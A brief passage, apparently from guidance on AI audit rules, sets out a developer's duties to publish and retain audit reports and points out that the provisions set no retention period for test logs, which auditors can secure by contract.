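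The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, whether or not the findings are favourable. It has to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The audit provisions set no such period for the test logs, so an auditor who may need to trace a figure back to its transcripts should have the contract require that the logs be kept.
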